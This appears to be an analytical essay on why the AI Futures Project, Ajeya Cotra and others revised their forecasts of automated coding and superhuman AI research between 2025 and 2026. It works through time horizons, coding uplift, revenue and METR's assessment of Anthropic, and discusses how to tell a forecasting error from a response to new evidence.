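The allowance he made in April for undiscovered mistakes proved justified, because critics soon found several. He also adjusted the new model's date for AC to allow for such mistakes, but by less than he had for the old model, because the group had tested the new one much more thoroughly.

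### The AI Futures Model

The model that the group published in December 2025 covers the path to superintelligence in three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The model still extrapolates time horizons, but it ties them to effective compute instead of calendar time, so progress slows if a company's supply of chips or researchers grows more slowly. It also allows for AI helping with research and for each doubling of the time horizon being easier than the last.

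The second stage runs from AC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI needs research taste for this, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding alone helps only to a limited extent, because a company can code far more experiments than it has the computing power to run. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated and how quickly that taste improves.

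In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better taste produces better AI, which has better taste, but new ideas also become harder to find. With the old model's median parameters, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only taste improves. Growing computing power still contributes to progress, and the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

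Slower expected progress after coding is automated explains part of the delay in the AGI medians. In April, Lifland expected AGI a year after SC. In December, he expected AC in mid-2032 and AGI two and a half years after that. His AGI date moved three and a half years later in total. Because AC is an easier milestone than SC, his forecast for coding automation moved by at least two years, so the stages after coding account for at most a year and a half of the AGI delay.

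### Where the model's later dates came from

The group compared the two models using Lifland's median parameters. The time-horizon method had put the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and in September 2028 if every doubling took the same time. The new model put it in December 2031, about five years after the first date and three and a quarter years after the second. The group broke down the five-year difference because the new model's median parameters also make each doubling faster than the last.

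| Change | Effect on the SC date | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in measured 80% time horizons than the old parameters implied | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other parameter changes | about 0.4 years | Unclear |
| Smaller speed-up of research before SC | about 2 years | Mostly corrections |
| Slower expected growth in computation and staff | about 1 year | Unclear |
| Computation needed for experiments | about 1 year | New structure |

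New data clearly account for 0.6 of the five years. Even if both unclear items also came entirely from new data, the total would be two years. This agrees with the group's conclusion that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

The figure of 0.6 years is open to question. The group counted only horizons at an 80% success rate, and acknowledged that this left out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50%. There was also little data. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That implies a doubling time of about seven months counting from Claude's release in February, or a little over five counting from 1 April, the date the AI Futures Project gives for the model's publication. The group got about four months from the April date because it counted 3.2 months to GPT-5's release instead of 4.2.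 By early December it had raised its estimate of the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, and it said that results since April were not the main reason.

Corrections account for between one and two years of the shift. The two-year item for a smaller speed-up of research combines the neglect of diminishing returns, which the authors hadn't noticed, with multipliers that rose too quickly on the way to SC. They attribute half of the excess in the multipliers to the bug and half to an interpolation method that they now consider too optimistic. They don't say how the two years divide between diminishing returns and multipliers, so the corrections could come to anything from one year, if the multipliers account for all of it, to two, if diminishing returns do. In the old model, fixing the neglect of diminishing returns added 13 months and fixing the bug added 9, which suggests a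 figure near two years. But the fix for diminishing returns also counted computation as part of research effort, so some of its 13 months may overlap with the last row of the table.

That row reflects a change in the model's structure, since the old model treated labour as the only input to better software. A commenter had already raised the need for computation in 2022, as an objection to Cotra's argument about automating AI research.

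The breakdown doesn't show how much each cause moved the authors' own medians, because it covers only one milestone, one method and Lifland's parameters. By August, Kokotajlo's AGI median had already moved about a year and a half of the eventual two and a half years, and the only recorded reason is his conversation with Greenblatt. Corrections to the old model may have influenced him by then, but he didn't say so.

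The new model also kept the assumption that titotal had attacked most, that each doubling takes less time than the last. When Kokotajlo made the doublings constant and left his other parameters alone, his date for AC moved five years later, to 2034, a shift as large as the combined effect of all the changes in the table. Constant doublings at the faster pace seen since 2024, about four months each, gave 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity. One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, could by itself move AC from 2028 to 2049.

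## Why the same authors returned to earlier dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts three times in 2026, each time to earlier dates. By August, Kokotajlo expected automated coding (AC) about two years sooner than he had at the start of the year. In November he and his colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

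| Forecast | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The authors' evidence became harder to check as the year went on. In April they relied mainly on public tests of AI models. By August they were giving more weight to surveys of AI company staff, and in November they relied heavily on an outside assessment of Anthropic that the company had partly redacted.

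### April: faster time horizons

A forecaster using the December 2025 model had to choose the time horizon's current doubling time and the horizon required for AC. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years of working time to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

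METR's tests provide direct evidence about the doubling time, though the forecasters still had to choose a figure. The required horizon is a judgement, since nobody can measure it before AC exists. To see how much each change matters, suppose AI currently has a one-hour horizon, a working year has 2,000 hours, and every doubling takes the same time.

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months to AC |
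|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.6 | 69 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.6 | 50 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 11.0 | 44 |

The faster doubling shortens the forecast by 19 months, and the lower requirement shortens it by another 6. If the lower requirement is applied first, its share rises to about a third, but the doubling time still accounts for most of the change. Lifland's forecast supports this, because his median also moved by about a year and a half even though the AI Futures Project lists no change to his required horizon.

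Some of the faster doubling came from METR's release of version 1.1 of its time-horizon measurements, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The old doubling time was seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, while the new data suggested 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The rest came from a closer analysis of older results and from new models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend seen since 2024. The group did not say how much each contributed.

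Kokotajlo had expected the trend to slow within a year or two, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. A few more months of fast growth were evidence against an immediate slowdown, but most of that period was still to come.

Another reason was the revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The authors also gave a little weight, but only a little, to AI company researchers they respected who still predicted that AI would soon automate AI research. They had a sensible argument for giving these predictions some weight. If nobody at the companies had thought AC possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the predictions of those who did expect it had to count slightly in its favour.

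### August: coding uplift and revenue

By August the authors wanted to depend less on time horizons. They didn't know what horizon corresponds to AC, or even whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagreed widely about how much faster each doubling becomes. So they added two other ways of estimating when AC will arrive. Each author combined all three using their own weights, with the most weight on coding uplift.

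The AI Futures Project illustrated the uplift method with a simple model in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The model subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

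Changing one of his estimates at a time shows which ones matter.

| Estimate changed | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift at AC is 32, not 20 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.2, not 2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4, not 2 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |

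The uplift needed for AC has little effect on the result. This is an advantage over time horizons, because Lifland's range for the required horizon had spanned centuries. But the result depends heavily on how much AI helps engineers now, and estimates of that differ greatly. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, reported an average uplift of 4.

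In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that a literal fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. He considered this very unlikely.

The surveys are also weak evidence about the doubling time. Anthropic's figures rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

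The authors argued that staff exaggeration would not distort the doubling time if staff exaggerated equally in both surveys. But the 1.25 was a median among staff chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the apparent growth may come from differences between the surveys. In May, after reviewing the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and had warned that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

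The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The authors extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it reached AC. The index was rising by about 15 points a year and Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the authors expected growth to slow, so they assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies excluding Google had grown 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

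All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which encouraged Kokotajlo because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for every method and used the same projections of effective compute. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift estimates.

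The full model gave Kokotajlo an earlier date than May 2028 because uplift in the model grows faster as AI gets close to doing every coding task. He moved that result one month earlier, to November 2027. Lifland moved his result later to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, who was giving a forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident and settled on January 2029. The authors differed widely on the risk of a long delay. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

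Some changes to the model made its dates later. The authors corrected the old code's assumption that AI was not yet speeding up research, which was becoming less true and would have made AC appear too early. They also added the time needed to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast progress after AC less likely.

### Comparing events with the AI 2027 story

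Kokotajlo also used the story itself to forecast. If events follow roughly the course he and his co-authors described, but more slowly, a reader can stretch the story's remaining schedule to match. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. In August the group put it at 70% to 90%.

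The February figure combined several kinds of prediction:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The story had predicted 85%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- Coding uplift was behind schedule, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it was when the story began.
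- Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that reached SC when the story did, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve on the website.

The result also depended on how the authors averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures.

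Part of the rise by August reflects changes in what was graded rather than faster progress. The authors removed predictions they considered old, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been one of the clearest shortfalls. They also dropped an estimate of the leading Chinese company's computing power for lack of data, and began grading public and internal uplift separately. None of this is unreasonable, but the 65% and the 70% to 90% are averages of different sets of predictions.

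The stretched date depends on the start and end dates used. Kokotajlo counted from April 2025 and placed AC at the start of 2027 in the story. At 75% of the story's pace, AC arrives at 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/0.75, or about 2027.6, which is August 2027. Stretching only the months between August 2026 and January 2027 would give February 2027, which is half a year too early because it ignores how far events had already fallen behind. The website's graph had superhuman coding arriving in March 2027, and using that as the end date moves the result to about November 2027.

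Even when done properly, the calculation assumes a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that a constant pace of 65% would put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, that period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In November the group announced that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story. This measures only how much AI speeds up AI progress, so it can't be used in place of the August average. It implies that events covered 24 months of the story in 19 months, about 1.26 times its pace. With that figure, Kokotajlo's formula would put AC in about August 2026, when his own median for it was still 15 months away.

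### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision depended mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

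METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but that covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

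METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The index can also show less improvement as models approach the maximum score on more of its tests.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers had seen early signs that it might soon.

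Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR disclosed what kinds of evidence it had seen. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work.

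Some of the evidence for a speed-up is public, but most of the evidence that AI caused it is not. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica still considered the central finding significant and noted that METR had found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

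### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If AI causes 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the bottom of METR's range, 2.4 for the top, and 1.3 for the all-developer figure of 1.4.

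The estimate of 1.7 was a large surprise given the AI Futures Model's forecasts. The authors had last updated them less than three months earlier, and even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November 2026. An estimate of 1.3 would have been easier to reconcile with those forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, because staff at the AI companies had been warning of fast progress all along and, six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

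All the authors now forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier in three months. The authors' estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They called METR's assessment their biggest source of evidence and used several methods to turn it into a date.

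| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

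The authors got the earliest date by leaving the model's structure and parameter ranges unchanged but keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In a typical one of these simulations, AI in September 2026 already matched a median researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of those simulations.

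Filtering works well if the model was right and events took one of its less likely paths. If the model was wrong, the surviving simulations may have matched the 1.7 for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor guide to what comes next. The less probable a result was under the model, the more reason there is to suspect that the model was wrong.

The authors examined changes to the parameters and structure that might explain the failure, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerned AI coding close to the AC level. Davidson has also suggested stronger coding uplift than expected, or better performance at AI research more generally.

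The date of SAR depends on which explanation is right. If most of the speed-up comes from coding, the shortage of computing power for experiments may soon limit it. If AI is also getting better at choosing which experiments to run, SAR is closer. There was already some evidence of such improvement in August, when Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research showing that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

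The model may also have been less wrong than it seemed, if AI is not responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to produce the speed-up. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so if growth in training computation hasn't sped up, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

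Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the work done, so improving algorithms two to three times faster requires AI to speed up the work four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when progress is fast. Cotra therefore estimated that AI must speed up the work about tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported.

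Karthik Tadepalli saw such a large figure as a reason to doubt the explanation. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He pointed out that the twelvefold figure came from informal polls in which staff replied with emojis. He argued that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models, and he doubted that the researchers would agree.

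OpenAI had asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculated that this corresponds to working only 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

This comparison is stronger evidence than the emoji polls because it makes people consider what they would give up. It leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided, and Tadepalli thought the true figure was somewhat higher. But GPT-5.2's contribution is unlikely to explain the difference from Cotra's tenfold figure. In September 2025, even Anthropic's heavy users of Claude Code had reported an uplift of only 1.25. However, the two companies may differ, and METR saw internal evidence that Tadepalli did not.

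His other explanation was faster growth in computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but he argued that it had not done so for experiments. Using a model by Greenblatt, he estimated that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 30% of a twofold acceleration, compared with the roughly 20% that METR left for all causes other than AI. If the true acceleration is 1.4, only a factor of 1.13 remains to be explained, which is close to what the OpenAI survey implies for AI's help.

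Tadepalli did not have figures for Anthropic's experiments. He inferred the growth from incentives, since a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power. That incentive makes the growth plausible, but it also makes AI an indirect cause of it.

The timing suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist, an earlier critic of Cotra's model, noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points per year after that, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled.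 Nobody had credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough in 2024.

This would also help explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when other developers are included. METR agrees that causes other than AI contributed in late 2025, but it thinks AI has since become the main reason progress is still fast. Anthropic redacted the evidence for that later shift. Future scores should help separate the two explanations, because a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic improving at a steady new rate, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising that rate.

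Mythos, a larger family of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026, also makes the trend harder to interpret. The scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in speed, but the unreleased models that METR included make that unlikely. However, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. That would still be a considerable acceleration, though smaller than METR's main estimate.

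Google DeepMind's recovery is also evidence against AI assistance being the main cause of fast progress. Tadepalli had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's better internal models to keep them ahead of DeepMind. Six months earlier, DeepMind's public models had been far behind theirs, but its new ones, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, did very well on benchmarks. He had seen no good explanation of how DeepMind could catch up if the internal models assisting its research were weaker. He also thought DeepMind's published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic.

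Tadepalli accepted that DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind. DeepMind may also have caught up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, so its progress doesn't show that Anthropic gained little from AI. But the difference between the companies is a reason not to treat Anthropic's figure as the industry-wide rate.

### From automated research to superintelligence

Even if METR is right about Anthropic, its findings bear more directly on SAR than on TED-AI. Tadepalli argued that people with later timelines usually doubt that AI able to automate AI research will quickly master other fields, where progress may depend on data that is hard to collect. METR studied only AI research at one company, so its assessment shouldn't change their minds. This is a strong objection to the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028, but a much weaker one to its forecast for SAR.

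Davidson, whose earlier model had extended Cotra's, responded to the same evidence in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards, which would require AI to keep improving itself at an accelerating rate without any increase in computing power.

He divided the process into three steps: more capable AI does more research work, the extra work increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings made him think the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because two years' worth of progress on the index had brought a surprisingly large increase in useful work. His view of the second step changed only slightly. Progress had doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the idea that extra research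 work is nearly useless without more chips. But a shortage of computing power could still keep progress from accelerating beyond several times today's pace.

The third step of Davidson's argument bears on the sceptics' case. If AI did little extra work but Anthropic's progress doubled anyway, then a given amount of research effort must be producing more improvement than people thought, which would itself make an intelligence explosion more likely. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion if hiring or computation for experiments also grew much faster, and Tadepalli's argument about experiments supports that reply. Davidson remained less confident than the AI Futures Project. He thought the feedback could still turn out too weak to sustain an explosion, but he expected automating AI research to make progress much faster either way.

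## Deciding whether a change was an error or new evidence

After METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November 2026, the AI Futures Project's authors looked for the mistake in their model. There may not be one, because a forecast can miss without containing a mistake. A value was an error if a careful analyst could have reached the better one with the information available when the author published the forecast.

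To apply this test, a reader looks for the earliest public source for the better value and checks whether it predates the forecast. If it does, the reader then checks whether the author had a reason to set it aside. Whether the forecast came true doesn't settle the question, because two mistakes can cancel each other out.

A change reflects new evidence if the information behind it became available only after the forecast was published, even if the fact itself is older. Cotra and AI 2027 both had to change an estimate for the year in which they published. Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which was an error because she could have found this out by asking what large companies paid. AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, but the METR study that pointed to this came out that July. That change was therefore mostly a response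 to new evidence, even though one of the authors later described the estimate as higher than it should have been.

Authors also change their minds when they think of a new argument, without learning any new facts. Cotra's 2022 argument that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world used no information she lacked in 2020, so strictly the change corrected an error. But no analyst thinks of every argument, so a fairer test is whether someone had already made the argument where the author could find it.

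Even the author may not know whether a revision corrected an error or responded to new evidence. Kokotajlo credited Lifland and Jurkovic's argument for his move to 2028 in February 2025. But he added, in a remark the AI Futures Project reprinted, that the argument probably convinced him because events had already shaped his intuitions. He mentioned the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

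### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published her forecasts for the year, including one for the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, that METR would report for any model by 31 December. The leading model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

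Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. That was already half of her forecast for December, with ten months to go. She now guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

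This may not have been a simple surprise. In her footnotes, Cotra redid the January calculation with a doubling time of 118 days, which METR's original paper had given for the period since 2024. A year contains 365/118, or about 3.09, such doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^3.09, or about 8.5, from five hours to about 43.

Other rates were available. Five months before Cotra's forecast, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days, about 50% faster than the historical pace. The table applies each rate to a five-hour horizon, counting first from 1 January, as Cotra did, and then from 24 November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out.

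| Basis for the rate | Doubling time | End of 2026, from 1 January | End of 2026, from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Cotra's rule of thumb | half a year | 20 hours | 23 hours |
| Greenblatt's figure for 2025, as of August | 135 days | 33 hours | 39 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 as a whole | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

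Cotra's rule of thumb was two doublings a year. She knew the strict long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she forecast 24 because growth might have sped up. She noticed only in March that she had started counting a month late. With the right start date, the rule of thumb alone gives 23 hours, so her forecast of 24 allowed for almost none of the faster growth she had meant to include.

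Cotra's median could still be a reasonable compromise between METR's long-run trend and its trend since 2024. Someone who gave the two trends even odds, counting from January as she did, would get a median of about 27 hours. Her 80th percentile of about 40 hours is harder to defend. With the same even odds, and an even chance of beating whichever trend holds, the chance of exceeding 43 hours is at least 25%, so the 80th percentile must be above 43. Cotra came to the same conclusion, writing that "my median and especially my 80th percentile should have been higher to begin with."

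This is the clearest error in any of the revisions. The better figure was in a paper she knew well, and she took the faster rate seriously, but she didn't do the calculation and gave no argument for leaving it out. She explained that the rate for 2025 had been less salient to her than the rule of thumb, and suggested that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year than from the previous seven. By Greenblatt's figures, the 2024 rate of 185 days would have been too slow for 2025, but closer than the historical 210 days.

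Opus 4.6's result was also a real surprise. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's newer set of tasks. If the horizon had doubled every 118 days from there, it would have reached about 8.3 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, and if it had doubled every 3.5 months, it would still have been under nine. METR estimated 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which doesn't rule out either rate.

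Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and people had been timed on only five of them. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take one person weeks or months.

We can use her new forecast to estimate how much of the change was error. The forecast rose from 24 hours to 100, which is 2.06 doublings. She could have raised it to 43 hours in January, and that part of the rise is 0.84 doublings, or about 40% of the total. With the right start date, the January figure becomes 53 hours and the share rises to about 55%. So roughly half of the revision corrected an error, and the rest came from February's results and an argument about long tasks.

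The argument is that long tasks can be divided up more easily than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging one failing test, but they can share a month-long project. A year-long project may be little more than a collection of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing the others. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, had proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to do it. On that view, the length of the tasks AI can do, measured as usual by one person's working time, should start to grow faster than exponentially at about this point.

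Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Little in her argument depends on Opus 4.6, so by the test she could have made it in January. The argument mattered less then, when the best models struggled with tasks longer than a working day.

In January she also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that firing all the human technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. Other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, told her this seemed a bit high. By March she again thought 10% was about right. Comparing the two published numbers would not reveal that her confidence in the forecast had fallen and recovered in between.

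### Defensible judgements, long shots and new definitions

A revision can correct an error even when the original judgement was defensible. In December 2025 Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5.5 months, although Greenblatt's figure of 135 days (about 4.4 months) had been public since August. Unlike Cotra, Kokotajlo had a reason to expect slower growth, because there was a limit to how fast companies could keep expanding reinforcement learning. A careful analyst could have agreed with him. But when he cut the figure to four months in April, the AI Futures Project listed "further analysis of the doubling time implied by existing data points" among the reasons. That part of the change corrected an error, or at least an incomplete analysis.

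Admitting that an estimate is weak doesn't make it defensible. In 2020, Cotra warned that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). Her warning helped readers see which estimate might be wrong, but a careful analyst would have spent more time on a number that affected the forecast date so much.

Mistakes in other people's data are harder to classify. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then found a bug and lowered the estimate to 12. A forecaster who relied on the first estimate in February made no error. Cotra's forecast of AI companies' 2025 revenue is less clear. She predicted $17 billion and the result was $30.5 billion, but she had started from the forecasting survey's figure of about $4.5 billion for 2024. A friend later told her the true figure was nearer $6.4 billion. The same growth rate would then have given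 about $24 billion, closing more than half of the gap. She could have checked the survey's figure, though few respondents would.

Unlikely outcomes sometimes happen even when a forecast is sound. Someone who gives each of 25 independent outcomes a 4% chance should expect about one of them to happen. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project was surprised by a speed-up to which its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance. Suppose the authors had been 80% sure that their model was sound, and that this much acceleration had a 30% chance if it was not. The chance that the model is sound then falls to (0.8 × 0.04)/(0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 35%, so the authors had good reason to suspect the model but not enough to be sure that it was broken.

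Even if it was broken, the authors may not have made an error. METR had internal data that outsiders lacked in August, and found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Greenblatt, working separately, had also expected a much smaller speed-up. The strongest argument that the authors did make an error is that Anthropic's staff had already reported large gains in April. But the authors knew about those reports and gave reasons for discounting them, so this looks more like a defensible judgement than an oversight.

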